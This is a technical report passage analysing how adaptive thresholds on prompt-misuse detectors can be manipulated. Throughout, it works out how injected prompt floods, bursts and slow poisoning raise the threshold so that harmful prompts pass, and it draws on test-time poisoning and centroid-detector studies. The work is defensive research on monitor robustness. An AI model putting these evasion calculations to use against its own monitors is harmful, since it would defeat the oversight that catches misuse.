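The median-based rule gives the same T whether the flood prompts score −3 or −5, because it depends on how many prompts lie far from the centre, not on how far away they are. Its breakdown point is 50%, but large floods below that point still do harm. When prompts that score −5 make up 20% of the window, the median-based T rises to 2.90 and the detection rate falls to 54%. Prompts at the centre shrink the MAD and lower T slightly. If more than half the scores are identical, the MAD is zero and T equals the median. This could happen without an attacker if the detector rounds its scores and most benign prompts round to 0.00.

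In exchange for this resistance, the median-based rule has to assume that the tail has a normal shape. The MAD describes only the middle half of the scores, and the rule multiplies it by 1.4826k to estimate the point that 1% of scores exceed, where T belongs. If the benign scores instead followed a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and longer tails, the median-based rule would flag 4.6% of benign prompts for a 1% target. The mean-based rule would flag 1.9%, because long tails increase the standard deviation and so raise T. The 99th percentile would flag 1% whatever the shape. If the scores were spread evenly between two limits, the mean-based and median-based rules would both put T above the upper limit and flag nothing.

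An operator can avoid assuming that scores are normally distributed by choosing the multiple k from trusted benign prompts, but k will then go out of date if the tail changes. Suppose security researchers start using the model, and their legitimate prompts make up 2% of traffic and score about as high as harmful ones. The median and the MAD barely move, as would also be the case if attackers had sent the high-scoring prompts. With k still at 2.33, the false-positive rate rises to 2.2%, and most of the false alarms fall on the researchers.

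### Fitting two groups to unlabeled scores

A mixture rule tries to separate benign from harmful scores before it measures anything. Hakim, Afzal and colleagues (2026), in *CyberCane*, tested such a rule on phishing detectors. They fitted two normal curves to the scores of unlabeled mail, treated the lower curve as the legitimate mail, and set T at its (1 − b) quantile, where b is the false-positive rate that the organization will accept. If the lower curve has mean μ₀ and standard deviation σ₀, a budget of 1% gives

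$$T = \mu_0 + 2.33\,\sigma_0$$

This is the formula from the start of the section, applied only to the scores that the fit assigns to legitimate mail. If the fit works, a surge in phishing enlarges the upper curve but does not change T.

Privacy rules make it hard for an organization to collect its own labeled legitimate mail, so it calibrates phishing detectors on old public collections. Misuse detectors share this problem. CyberCane's developers set thresholds for a 1% false-positive rate on mail from 2002 and applied them to DataPhish 2025, a collection of emails written by people and language models. Conventional trained classifiers flagged 20% to 23% of the legitimate mail. CyberCane, which scores an email mainly by its similarity to known phishing, flagged 5.4%.

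They then reset the thresholds with the mixture rule. Each cell below gives the false-positive rate, then the detection rate.

| Mail used for the original calibration | CyberCane, original T | CyberCane, mixture T | Best trained classifier, mixture T |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpamAssassin (2002) | 5.4% / 86.4% | 0.3% / 62.1% | 5.0% / 91.7% |
| CEAS (2008) | 1.4% / 78.4% | 0.3% / 62.0% | 8.3% / 96.4% |
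| Ling-Spam (an academic mailing list) | 26.9% / 94.7% | 0.3% / 62.1% | 0.8% / 66.0% |

CyberCane stayed within its false-positive budget every time, but its rate of 0.3% against a target of 1% means that the rule set T too high. With the SpamAssassin calibration, the change lowered detection by 24 points. The trained classifiers remained well over budget in two of the three cases. The researchers also gave each method the true share of phishing in the pool, which no operator would know. That did not help, and every method had a false-positive rate between 5.5% and 8.5%.

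In a second test, they kept the phishing fixed and switched only the legitimate mail among the three older collections. The mixture rule largely corrected the trained classifiers' thresholds. The best classifier had false-positive rates between 0.2% and 3.4%, compared with up to 58.4% under the original thresholds. CyberCane's rate fell in two pairings, from 16.0% to 3.9% and from 11.0% to 1.7%, but rose in the other four, for example from 0.0% to 1.8%. Hakim and colleagues still consider label-free recalibration worth applying to any detector, but their figures support this more clearly for a threshold known to be badly wrong than for one that already works.

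This rule is harder to apply to misuse detection. DataPhish held 4,500 phishing emails and 3,800 legitimate ones before the researchers removed near-duplicates of their training data, so there was a sizeable second group to find. If only 0.4% of prompts are harmful, the second curve may instead fit some other cluster, such as benign questions about computer security.

#### An injected third group

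The study did not test an attacker who adds mail to the unlabeled pool, so what follows is inferred from how the fit works.

Two curves can describe only two groups, so if an attacker adds a third, the fit has to merge two of them or ignore one. In the worked case, with too few harmful prompts to matter, if the attacker fills 5% of the window with prompts that score around −5, with a standard deviation of 0.3, the best fit gives the lower curve to those prompts and the upper curve to everything else. T then drops to about −4.3, and the detector flags practically all real traffic.

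An operator would notice that within minutes and could easily fix it by treating the larger group as benign instead of the lower one, which returns T to about 2.33. With this precaution, the mixture rule withstands a flood that defeats the mean-based rule, because the second curve fits the injected prompts.

To raise T, an attacker could inject a group of prompts with very high scores. If the upper curve moves to cover them, the lower one has to cover both benign and harmful traffic. When a fifth of the remaining traffic is harmful, as might happen with email, the merged group has a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 1.56, so T is 4.23 and the detection rate is 11%. When 0.5% is harmful, the merger raises T only to 2.39. Against a misuse detector, an attacker would probably do better with scores slightly above the benign ones, so that the lower curve stretches to include them. How often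 a fit would stretch instead of separating the two groups depends on its starting values and the spread of the injected scores, and would have to be measured by experiment.

### Poisoning experiments on image classifiers

The closest experiments on averages and spreads come from test-time adaptation, in which an image classifier adjusts itself to unlabeled images as they arrive. Many classifiers contain batch-normalization layers, which subtract a mean from each internal feature and divide by a standard deviation. These two values normally come from training, but an adaptive classifier recomputes them from the current batch so that foggy images, for example, still produce features on the usual scale. This resembles Shire and Kim's restandardization of a probe's inputs, but happens at many layers of the network.

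Wu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation*, showed that a few malicious images in a batch can change the predictions for the others. Their simulated attacker knew the model's weights and could see the other images in the batch. The attacker adjusted the pixels of the malicious images step by step until the recomputed batch statistics made the model assign a chosen wrong label to a targeted, unaltered image. With 5% of the batch malicious, the attack succeeded more than 92% of the time on ImageNet-C, a collection of photographs degraded by noise, blur and simulated weather. As defenses, the researchers proposed mixing the batch statistics with the stored ones from training and starting from a model already hardened against altered images.

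In *Test-Time Poisoning Attacks Against Test-Time Adaptation Models*, Cong, He and colleagues (2023) gave the attacker much less information. The attacker could submit images but could not see the model's weights or answers, and prepared the images on a substitute model trained on similar data. Ten poisoned images reduced the accuracy of one adaptive classifier from 76.20% to 41.83%. That classifier retrains part of its network on each incoming image, so the damage came from ten training steps rather than a shifted average. When poisoned images made up a tenth of the stream, accuracy fell by about 6 points. The four defences the researchers tried were ineffective.

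Su, Li and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation* that both attacks depended on conditions generous to the attacker. The first attacker could read other users' images and the model's current weights, and the second delivered all the poison before adaptation began. Su and colleagues gave the attacker only the model's design and initial weights, and required the poison to arrive among other users' images. They adapted both attacks to these rules and tested them on CIFAR10-C, a set of small degraded pictures. With an adaptation method called TENT, the error rate on benign images was 19.7% without an attack, 26.0% under the attack from Wu and colleagues, and 33.8% under the one from Cong and colleagues.

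The researchers concluded that earlier work may have overestimated the risk, but the risk depends heavily on the adaptation method. Their new attack raised TENT's error rate to 73.9%, compared with 43.8% for a classifier that did not adapt. No attack spread evenly over the stream added more than 3 points to the error rates of CoTTA and ROID, two methods that average their updates over a long period. The researchers also added three safeguards to a simple adaptive method: skipping images the model was unsure about, requiring consistent answers on altered copies, and updating slowly. Together these lowered the error rate under the new attack from 73.9% to 19.8%.

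#### Replacing the mean with the median

Park, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *MedBN*, tested a defence that subtracts the batch median from each feature instead of the mean. They proved that the median stays within the range of the benign values as long as those are in the majority. They then attacked batches of 200 images, simulating an attacker who knew about the defence and could optimize against it. The table shows results for the simplest adaptive classifier, which only recomputes its normalization statistics.

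| Images | Malicious share | Attack success, mean | Attack success, median | Error without attack, mean | Error without attack, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10-C | 20% | 83.9% | 19.2% | 14.9% | 15.2% |
| CIFAR100-C | 20% | 91.8% | 2.8% | 40.1% | 40.8% |
| ImageNet-C | 10% | 97.8% | 0.4% | 66.6% | 69.6% |

The defence weakened as the malicious share grew. On CIFAR10-C, attacks succeeded 38.3% of the time when 40% of the batch was malicious, compared with 99.5% when the mean was used.

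MedBN uses the median only for the centre. For the spread, Park and colleagues kept an average, the mean squared distance from the median. They had also tried the median absolute deviation, which defended well but made the classifier substantially less accurate.

Copying that compromise into a threshold rule would be a mistake. Suppose T in the worked case is the median plus 2.33 times MedBN's measure of spread. If an attacker again fills 5% of the window with prompts that score −5, T rises to 3.36, compared with 3.15 under the plain mean-based rule. The low scores still widen the spread, but they lower the median less than the mean, so the drop in the centre offsets less of the increase in T. A threshold rule needs a robust spread even more than a robust centre, because it multiplies the spread by k.

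#### When only the threshold adapts

The image experiments support the claim that recomputing averages from unlabeled inputs lets some users affect the results of others, and that using medians limits the effect. Their success rates don't carry over to misuse detectors, because an adaptive image classifier recomputes a great many averages, which an attacker can tune together to change the label of one picture. In a misuse detector that recalibrates, the attacker can move only the threshold, T. Raising T can't make the detector miss one harmful prompt while still flagging another with a lower score.

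Five percent of a 200-image batch is ten images, while 5% of a 100,000-prompt window is 5,000 prompts. Attackers can also adjust pixels in tiny steps towards a goal, but they must build prompts from whole words.

The threshold is the easier target in one respect, because the attacker doesn't need to know what anyone else sent. Su and colleagues objected that a realistic attacker cannot see other people's images, but this matters little when the target is a mean and a standard deviation. To loosen T, an attacker needs prompts with extreme scores and a rough idea of how traffic scores overall. Under a mean-based rule, the prompts can be entirely harmless.

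## Thresholds adjusted after every request

The rules so far compute T from a stored window of scores. A simpler scheme keeps only T and nudges it after each request. If the detector flags the request, T rises by η(1 − α), and if not, T falls by ηα. The step size, η, is in the same units as the scores. With e = 1 for a flagged request and e = 0 for any other, the rule is

$$T_{\text{new}} = T + \eta\,(e - \alpha)$$

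With η = 0.01 and a target rate of 1%, each flag raises T by 0.0099 and each unflagged request lowers it by 0.0001. One flag therefore offsets 99 unflagged requests, and T stays level on average when the detector flags 1% of traffic.

The rule comes from adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès (2021) introduced in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*. They wanted prediction ranges that contain the true value a chosen share of the time, even when the data change. In one test, they forecast the daily volatility of 12 stocks with a target of 90%. After each day's true value arrived, the method widened its later ranges if the value had fallen outside the range and narrowed them slightly if it had fallen inside. A fixed version failed badly on Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis, while the adaptive one stayed near 90%.

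Their version adjusts which quantile of past scores to use. *Online conformal prediction with decaying step sizes* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) analyzes the version above, which moves the threshold directly. No published experiment appears to have tested either version on a misuse detector by injecting prompts, so the figures for misuse detectors below are calculated from the rule.

### What the guarantee covers

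The rule has an unusually strong guarantee, with a short proof. Add up the updates over N requests, and everything cancels except the first and last values of T:

$$\text{share flagged} - \alpha = \frac{T_{N+1} - T_1}{\eta N}$$

If all scores lie between 0 and B, T can't stray far outside that range. Above B the detector flags nothing, so T falls, and below 0 it flags everything, so T rises. The share flagged therefore differs from α by at most

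$$\frac{B+\eta}{\eta N}$$

With B = 10 and η = 0.01, the difference after a million requests is at most 0.1 percentage points. The proof does not depend on where the scores come from. *Adaptive Conformal Inference through the Lens of Blackwell Approachability* (Principato and Stoltz, 2026) treats the procedure as a repeated game in which a malicious opponent may pick the data, and the guarantee still holds.

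This guarantee does not protect against manipulation. In the stock example, e recorded whether the true value fell outside the range, so the guarantee limited actual errors. Without labels, e records only whether the detector flagged a request, so the guarantee applies only to the share of all requests flagged. As with a window quantile, an attacker can send requests that get flagged, and 1% of traffic is enough to use up a 1% target.

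Atarmla (2026), in *The Price of Self-Calibration*, describes the guarantee as a property of the update rule: "it certifies that the bookkeeping closes, not that anything was watched." *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026) gives an example without an attacker, in which a rule of this kind ran on the scores of a system that answers multiple-choice questions. A change in the questions roughly quadrupled the miss rate of a fixed threshold, but the adaptive rule's miss rate barely moved from its 10% target. Someone monitoring only the adaptive rule's miss rate would have seen little sign of the change.

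### How injected prompts move the threshold

Suppose a share ε of requests comes from the attacker and always scores above T. Let F(T) be the share of other traffic that scores above T. The chance that the detector flags the next request is then ε + (1 − ε)F(T), so the expected movement of T is

$$\eta\,\big[(1-\varepsilon)F(T) + \varepsilon - \alpha\big]$$

If ε is below α, T rises until the bracket is zero, which happens when

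$$F(T) = \frac{\alpha-\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}$$

The threshold T settles at the same value as under the window quantile. In the worked case, with benign scores around 0 and harmful scores around 3, a sustained 0.9% share again moves T from 2.33 to 3.09.

If ε is above α, T does not settle within the range of other people's scores. After passing all of them, it keeps climbing by η(ε − α) per request. With η = 0.01 and an attacker supplying 2% of traffic, T rises one point every 10,000 requests. It stops climbing when it reaches the injected prompts' scores, because the detector then no longer flags all of them.

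#### A burst of flags

The rule differs most from a window quantile in how it responds to a short burst. If an attacker sends 100 prompts in a row that all score above 3.32, each raises T by 0.0099, so T goes from 2.33 to 3.32 and the detection rate drops from 75% to about 38%. The same 100 prompts in a 100,000-prompt window would raise a quantile threshold only to 2.37.

Each unflagged request lowers T by only 0.0001, so undoing the burst's effect takes 9,900 of them. In practice, recovery takes longer because the detector still flags a few ordinary prompts. After 9,900 ordinary requests, T would average about 2.56. On a service with 100,000 requests a day, recovery takes well over two hours, during which other people's harmful prompts are also less likely to be flagged.

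Other users' requests lower T during the burst, so the attack works less well on a busy service. T reaches about 3.26 if 1,000 requests arrive while the attacker sends the 100 prompts, and about 2.80 if 10,000 arrive.

A steady attack takes more prompts than a burst. Raising T to 2.9 takes 58 prompts sent in a row, but an attacker who supplies a constant 0.9% of traffic needs about 200 prompts, spread over about 22,000 requests, to reach the same level. To hold T at 3.32 after the burst, the attacker must keep supplying about 0.95% of traffic, the same share needed to hold a quantile threshold at that level.

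Flooding the detector with low-scoring prompts lowers T much more slowly, by 0.0001 per prompt, so the rule loosens up to 99 times as fast as it tightens. The imbalance grows as the target rate shrinks. At a target of 0.1%, one flag offsets 999 unflagged requests.

### The flags that a rise in T requires

The sum in the proof also implies that T rises by δ only if the detector flags δ/η more requests than the target rate allows for, however the attacker spaces them out. With η = 0.01, a rise of one point takes 100 excess flags.

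Atarmla uses the same sum to calculate what happens when every score shifts by δ and stays there, as it might after a model update. The detector produces δ/η extra flags, give or take one, and then returns to its target rate. An update that adds one point to every score therefore also produces about 100 extra flags. Flags are the rule's only input, so it raises T by the same amount after the update as after the attack. The higher T restores the intended false-positive rate after the update, but it lets harmful prompts through after the attack.

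An attacker can spread the excess flags over many requests. If T rises by one point over 100,000 requests, the overall flag rate increases only from 1.0% to 1.1%. Raising T this slowly takes about 775 injected prompts instead of 101, because T drifts down between injections and the attacker must also replace the ordinary flags that disappear as T rises.

Even so, the operator may be able to detect the attack from the flag count. The count varies less at random than it would under a fixed threshold, because each flag raises T and makes the next one less likely. Atarmla derives a formula for this variation and found it accurate to within 3% in 12 simulated configurations. In the worked case, the number of flags in 100,000 requests would have a standard deviation of about 6, compared with about 31 under a fixed threshold. An attack that raised T by 0.3 would add 30 flags, which is about five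 standard deviations but would look like only one if the operator used the fixed-threshold figure. These figures assume that requests arrive independently. Real traffic comes in clusters, so the count would vary more.

T holds the same information, so an operator can simply plot it. The plot will show that T has risen, but not why. Operators who accept slow changes as normal will also accept some slow manipulation. Atarmla proves a related limit for faults that shift the scores themselves. If a monitor must tolerate benign drift of up to v points per step, no decision rule can reliably detect every fault that moves the scores by up to 2v per step, because benign drift in the opposite direction can cancel half of the fault's effect.

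A sudden attack is easier to spot. *Setting the threshold for high throughput detectors* (2017) describes a system that regulated the alert rate of nearly 2,500 network anomaly detectors. The system usually gave between zero and four alerts a minute, but nearly 50 at the onset of a recorded attack. Its adaptive threshold lowered both the detection rate and the false-positive rate compared with a fixed one. The attacker was not trying to move the threshold, but a burst sent for that purpose would also produce a spike in alerts.

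### Step size, decay and clipping

A smaller step makes each injected prompt less effective but also slows the rule's response to real changes. In the worked case, the table starts from T = 2.33 with a 1% target.

| Step size (η) | T after 100 injected flags | Detection rate | Excess flags needed to follow a one-point rise in all scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 2.43 | 72% | 1,000 |
| 0.005 | 2.82 | 57% | 200 |
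| 0.01 | 3.32 | 38% | 100 |
| 0.02 | 4.31 | 10% | 50 |

In every row, 9,900 unflagged requests undo the burst, because the step size scales the rises and falls equally.

A step size that works for one target rate can fail badly at another. Gibbs and Candès used a step of 0.005 with a 10% target in the version that adjusts the quantile level. With the same step and a 1% target, three flags in a row would push that level below zero, where their convention makes the threshold infinite. The detector would then flag nothing for the next 97 requests. Ordinary false positives could trigger this without an attacker.

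*Online Conformal Inference with Retrospective Adjustment for Faster Adaptation to Distribution Shift* (Jun and Ohn, 2026) lists four published methods for handling sensitivity to step size. Methods that take larger steps when errors cluster would probably respond to an attacker's burst as they would to a real shift, which would let the attacker move the threshold in larger steps.

#### Steps that shrink over time

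The standard theory favors steps that shrink. Angelopoulos and colleagues proved that, with a constant step on a stable stream, T keeps returning to levels where the detector would flag everything or nothing. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) contains a similar theorem for scores that change over time. But with a small step, reaching those extremes by chance could take longer than any service will run. In the worked case, T normally stays within about 0.1 of its target. A run of 100 flags is all but impossible by chance, but an attacker can produce one.

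If the steps shrink at a suitable rate, T settles at the correct quantile of a stable stream. Suppose the step after t requests is $t^{-0.6}$. After a million requests, the step is 0.00025, and a burst of 100 flags raises T by 0.025. The same burst after 1,000 requests raises T by about 1.5, and because later steps are smaller, it takes about 52,000 unflagged requests to bring T back down. An operator using this schedule therefore needs to guard the early traffic most closely.

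Shrinking steps don't help against an attacker who keeps supplying the same share of traffic, since T settles at the quantile of all scores, including those of the injected requests. They also make the rule slow to adapt after a model update. After a million requests, T would need about 4,000 excess flags to follow a one-point rise in scores. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that an operator can enlarge the step again after a suspected shift and keep the long-run guarantee, provided this doesn't happen too often. If the system detects shifts from the same unlabeled traffic, an attacker may be able to trigger the larger step and then send the burst.

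#### Limits on T

Another option is to clip T to a fixed range. Without a limit, an attacker whose prompts score 40 could raise T to 40 by sending about 3,800 of them, and T would then take roughly 377,000 unflagged requests to recover. A ceiling of 3 would reduce recovery to about 6,700 unflagged requests.

Clipping invalidates the proof because the sum no longer accounts for every flag. *Efficient Online Conformal Selection with Limited Feedback* (Gollapudi, Kollias and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this can matter. One of its examples is a ride-sharing platform that chooses which drivers to contact so that at least one driver accepts in a set share of cases. The researchers constructed a case in which a run of failures pushed the control value to its ceiling. Further failures then had no effect, and the method kept making choices that failed.

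Their remedy is to leave the value unclipped and, when it gets too high, to take an action that is certain to succeed. A misuse detector would do the equivalent by flagging nothing until the share of flags fell back to α. That would restore the guarantee but give the attacker what they wanted, so an operator is better off losing the guarantee. With a ceiling of 3 and an attacker supplying 2% of traffic, the detector flags about 2.1% of requests, which is above its target, but it still catches half the harmful prompts. A later section covers the policy question of how tight to make such limits.

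A gentler method pulls T back toward a stored value. In *ConformalShift*, Vashagh and Vashagh (2026) studied a heart monitor whose thresholds move 0.5% of the way back to their starting values at every step. With the same pull and η = 0.01, the burst of 100 flags in the worked case would raise T by only 0.78, and half of that rise would disappear within about 140 requests.

However, a pull this strong prevents most of the recalibration. If a model update added one point to every score, a fixed threshold would flag 9.2% of benign prompts, and the rule with the pull would still flag 7.3%.

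### False reports about whether a score exceeded the threshold

The closest theory of how this rule can be manipulated concerns feedback that is sometimes wrong. In the usual setting, a system outputs a set of possible answers and then learns whether the true one was in it. *Online Conformal Prediction with Corrupted Feedback* (Wang, Zecchin and Simeone, 2026) studies the case where noise or an attacker can reverse that report. A false report of a miss raises the threshold when it should have fallen, and a false report of success lowers it when it should have risen.

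Let A be the number of false reports of a miss over N rounds, and C the number of misses falsely reported as successes. They prove that the actual miss rate differs from α by at most

$$\frac{B+\eta}{\eta N} + \frac{|A-C|}{N} + \frac{\max\{\alpha C,\ (1-\alpha)A\}}{N}$$

The first term is the old guarantee, which shrinks over time. The second is the imbalance between the two kinds of false report, which cancel each other out if they are equally common. The third accounts for false reports that push the threshold outside the range of possible scores, where correct reports would have pulled it back.

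Random reporting errors push the actual miss rate below the target, because successes greatly outnumber misses and so many more successes are reported as misses than the reverse. With a 10% target, if 5% of reports are reversed at random, the reported miss rate settles at 10% while the actual rate is about 5.6%. If 10% of reports are reversed, the actual rate goes to zero.

Wang and colleagues observed this over 10,000 rounds on CIFAR-100, a collection of images in 100 categories. As they raised the error rate, the unmodified rule listed almost every category. Its answers therefore included the true category nearly every time, instead of the intended 90% of the time, but were useless.

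They tested two repairs. The first ignores the report whenever the threshold is outside the range of possible scores, since the correct report is then certain. This produced smaller sets, but they still contained the true category too often. The second adds test rounds in which the system lists every answer or none. The correct report is known in these rounds, so the system can estimate how often reports are wrong and correct later updates. With 50 test rounds at the start, this kept the success rate close to 90% at all the error rates they tried.

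They also tested errors that came in long runs, with half of all reports wrong, on a task of predicting people's ratings of a photograph's attractiveness. The repair with test rounds stayed near its target when the tests were frequent, but drifted above it when they were too infrequent to track changes in the errors.

#### How injected prompts differ

An injected prompt has much the same effect on T as a false report of a miss. It adds a flag that ordinary traffic would not have produced, and no opposite error offsets it. If we count injected prompts as false reports, A/N is ε and C is zero, so the imbalance term is ε.

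The repairs don't carry over, because an injected prompt's score really does exceed T, so the report on it is true. Ignoring impossible reports would therefore not remove it. Test rounds, in which the operator briefly sets T above or below every possible score, wouldn't expose the attack either. The detector would correctly flag nothing in the first case and everything in the second, whether or not an attacker is present. To correct the update, the operator would need to know which requests came from the attacker, or how often prompts from a trusted source exceed T.

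### Reordering genuine events

An attacker can also exploit the rule without adding anything to the stream. In Vashagh and Vashagh's heart monitor, a classifier assigns each heartbeat to its most likely class. The monitor then lists every class whose score is at or below that class's threshold, so lowering a threshold makes the monitor more likely to leave that class out. Listing classes this way catches many ventricular beats, a kind of abnormal heartbeat, that the classifier has called normal. The monitor adjusts the thresholds using doctors' verified labels, which arrive a few beats later.

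The simulated attacker changed only the order of the 16 or 24 beats before a chosen ventricular beat, moving each by at most four or eight places. The recordings, labels and classifier outputs stayed the same. The attacker moved correctly listed ventricular beats earlier and missed ones later, which lowered the monitor's ventricular threshold just before the chosen beat arrived. In one recording, the threshold fell from 0.959 to 0.880. The chosen beat scored 0.906, above the new threshold, so the monitor no longer listed it as possibly ventricular.

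The attack hid four of six chosen beats with one classifier and six of ten with another. Random reorderings under the same limits hid 4.4% and 12.0%. Because so few beats were tested, the 95% intervals for the attack's success rates are wide, at 30% to 90% and 31% to 83%. On a second set of recordings, with the same settings, the attack hid 5 of 15 beats for each classifier, compared with about 5% for random reorderings. Reducing the maximum move from eight places to four lowered the first result to one of six.

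The attacker knew the whole system and could simulate it to find the best order, which an outsider could rarely do. The monitor also learned from true labels, which the misuse detectors here lack. The attack worked even with correct labels because the threshold depended on which labels had arrived when the monitor judged the chosen beat. Vashagh and Vashagh suggest verifying timestamps, rejecting old feedback and limiting large threshold changes, but did not test these defenses.

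A threshold adjusted after every request depends on the order of the requests, unlike a window quantile, which is the same for any order within the window. An attacker can't normally reorder other people's requests, but can choose when to send their own. If the attacker sends the burst of 100 prompts immediately before a harmful prompt that scores 3, T is 3.32 and the harmful prompt passes. If 9,900 ordinary requests arrive in between, T is back to about 2.56 and the detector flags the harmful prompt.

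## Thresholds learned only from traffic that passed

An attacker who wants to loosen a quantile threshold T has to inject prompts that score above it, and the detector flags nearly all of them on arrival. An operator might therefore recalibrate only on a window of traffic that passed. A flood of prompts that all score 40 would then have no effect on T.

With a percentile rule, this repair fails even when nobody is attacking. Suppose T starts at the 99th percentile of benign scores. The window then holds only the lower 99% of them, and the 99th percentile of what remains is below T. The next reset lowers T, the detector flags 1% of the prompts that used to pass, and the following window is missing those as well. After k resets, the share of the original benign traffic that the detector flags is

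$$1 - 0.99^{\,k+1}$$

In the worked case, where benign scores are around 0 and harmful scores around 3:

| Resets | T | False-positive rate | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.33 | 1.0% | 75% |
| 10 | 1.25 | 10.5% | 96% |
| 30 | 0.62 | 26.8% | 99% |
| 68 | 0.00 | 50.0% | 99.9% |

With one reset a day, the detector would flag half of all ordinary prompts in under ten weeks.

A higher percentile slows the decline but can't reverse it. Every score in the window is at or below T, so no percentile of the window can exceed T. If a model update raises everyone's scores, the rule has no way to bring the false-positive rate back down. (The rule that adjusts T after every request fares no better, since without the flagged requests T would only ever fall.)

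### A margin that lets the threshold rise

The operator can stop the decline by adding a fixed margin, δ, at each reset:

$$T_{\text{new}} = \text{99th percentile of passed scores} + \delta$$

In the worked case, a margin of 0.27 holds T at 2.33. The rule can also now adapt to a model update. If the update raises every score by one point, five resets bring the false-positive rate down from 9.2% to 1.6%. With a smaller margin of 0.1, however, T settles at 1.74 and the detector flags 4.1% of benign prompts.

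An attacker can also exploit the margin. Suppose slightly more than 1% of the prompts in the window come from the attacker and score just under T. The 99th percentile then lies just under T, and the reset raises T by almost δ. The attacker then sends prompts that score just under the new T, and repeats this after each reset. In a window of 100,000 passed prompts, four resets with about 1,000 injected prompts each would raise T from 2.33 to 3.41 and lower the detection rate from 75% to 34%. The attack would need about four times as many prompts as under the ordinary quantile rule, but the detector would flag none of them.

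The attack has practical difficulties. The attacker must know T to well within δ, because prompts that score 0.1 below T raise it by only 0.17. If the attacker supplies 500 prompts per reset instead of 1,000, T stops rising at about 2.62. The overall flag rate also falls to about 0.03% after four resets, which an operator could notice. Once the attacker stops, the first reset undoes about three quarters of the rise in T.

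### The theory of gradual poisoning

Kloft and Laskov (2012), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, worked out how far an attacker can push a detector that learns only from what it accepts. Their detector represents each item, such as a request to a web server, as a point with many coordinates. It keeps a centre, c, the average of a working set of n accepted points, and flags any new point x for which

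$$\lVert x - c\rVert > r$$

If the detector accepts the point, it updates c. An operator sets the acceptance radius r by hand, and it stays fixed. Kloft and Laskov chose a fixed radius partly because attackers could also poison one that adjusted itself.

The attacker wants the detector to accept a particular point A that now lies outside the radius. The attacker is assumed to know the detector's current state and to be able to add data but not alter existing data. Success is measured by the displacement D, the distance the centre has moved towards A in units of r. An injected point outside the radius has no effect, and one well inside it moves the centre only slightly. The most effective point therefore lies on the line from c to A, at the edge of the accepted region. After each injection the region shifts slightly, and the attacker places the next point at its new edge.

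How fast this works depends on what the detector discards to make room for a new point. If the attacker supplies all the new data, the results after i injected points are:

| What the detector discards | Displacement D |
|---|---|
| Nothing | at most ln(1 + i/n) |
| A point's worth of the current average ("average-out") | i/n |
| A random point | i/n on average |
| The oldest point | grows in proportion to i, much as for average-out |
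| The point nearest the new one | grows in proportion to i in simulations |

Nelson and Joseph had already found in 2006 that a detector that discards nothing is by far the hardest to move. With n = 1,000, shifting its centre by five radii takes at least 147,000 injected points, compared with 5,000 for average-out. But it also responds more and more slowly to real changes, which defeats the purpose of updating it.

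Discarding the nearest point seems safer because it keeps the working set varied, but in simulations its safety depended on the number of dimensions. Kloft and Laskov have no theorem for this rule, so they simulated it with 100 initial points in 2 to 100 dimensions. The centre moved about as slowly in few dimensions as when the detector discarded nothing, but in many dimensions it moved faster than under average-out.

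#### When the attacker supplies only part of the traffic

Next, they let each arriving point come from the attacker with probability ε and analyzed the average-out rule. They assumed that benign points are independent draws from a fixed distribution centred on the starting position, that all of them lie within r of it, and that the detector accepts every one. After i arrivals, the expected displacement under the best attack is

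$$E(D_i) = \left[1-\left(1-\frac{1-\varepsilon}{n}\right)^{i}\right]\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}$$

The bracket approaches 1 as i grows, so the expected displacement never exceeds ε/(1 − ε), however long the attack lasts. An attacker with 5% of the traffic can move the centre by about 0.053 radii, and one with half of it by a full radius. Benign points keep pulling the centre back, and eventually the two pulls balance. The variance of D goes to zero as n and i grow, so luck helps the attacker little over a long run with a large working set. Turned around, the formula gives the share an attacker needs to produce a displacement D:

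$$\varepsilon \ge \frac{D}{1+D}$$

The assumption that the detector accepts every benign point is generous. As the centre moves, some benign points on the far side fall outside the radius, and the pull back weakens. Kloft and Laskov therefore proved a version in which the detector drops such points but returns to its safe starting state whenever its false-positive rate exceeds a cap, β. This version also assumes that benign points are symmetrically distributed along the direction of the attack. The expected displacement is then at most

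$$\frac{\varepsilon+\beta(1-\varepsilon)}{(1-\varepsilon)(1-\beta)}$$

With ε at 5% and a cap of 0.5%, this comes to 0.058 radii instead of 0.053.

#### Tests on web traffic

To test the theory, the researchers recorded ten days of requests to web servers at a German research institute and described each request by the three-byte sequences in it. For attacks, they used 20 exploits from Metasploit, a collection of security testing tools. The nearest-out detector started with 250 points. An attacker with full control of the new data could get it to accept each exploit by injecting between 2% and 35% of that number.

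According to the formula, an attacker with partial control needed between 5.5% and 15.2% of the traffic, depending on the exploit. Simulations of the two extremes matched the formula. For the exploit that required 5.5%, the attack succeeded with 6% of the traffic and failed with 4.5%. For the one that required 15.2%, it succeeded with 16% and failed with 14%. The required shares were this small only because the exploits already lay close to the edge, between 0.06 and 0.18 radii outside it.

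### What carries over to a single score

A misuse detector that applied the same rule to its scores would set T at the mean of the passed scores plus a fixed margin r. In the worked case, with r = 2.33, T settles at 2.30 without an attack, because the missing top scores lower the mean slightly. If injected prompts scoring just under T then make up 5% of traffic, T rises to 2.43 and stops there, and the detection rate falls from 76% to 72%.

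The same 5% would raise the threshold under the percentile-plus-margin rule by 0.27 at every reset, without limit. Both rules exclude flagged prompts and add a fixed margin, but benign prompts lower the mean in proportion to their number, while 1% of the window is enough to determine the 99th percentile. The mean-based rule also adjusts faster to a model update. After a one-point rise in all scores, its false-positive rate falls to 1.1% in two resets.

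A fixed margin can't adapt to a longer or shorter tail. An operator could instead set the margin to 2.33 times the standard deviation of the passed scores, which is the self-adjusting radius that Kloft and Laskov avoided. Without an attack, T then settles at 2.19. If an attacker injects 5% of the traffic just under T, T rises to about 2.8 and the detection rate drops from 79% to 59%. If the attacker's share exceeds 15.6%, T climbs without limit, because each batch of injected prompts widens the spread enough to admit a higher-scoring batch at the next reset.

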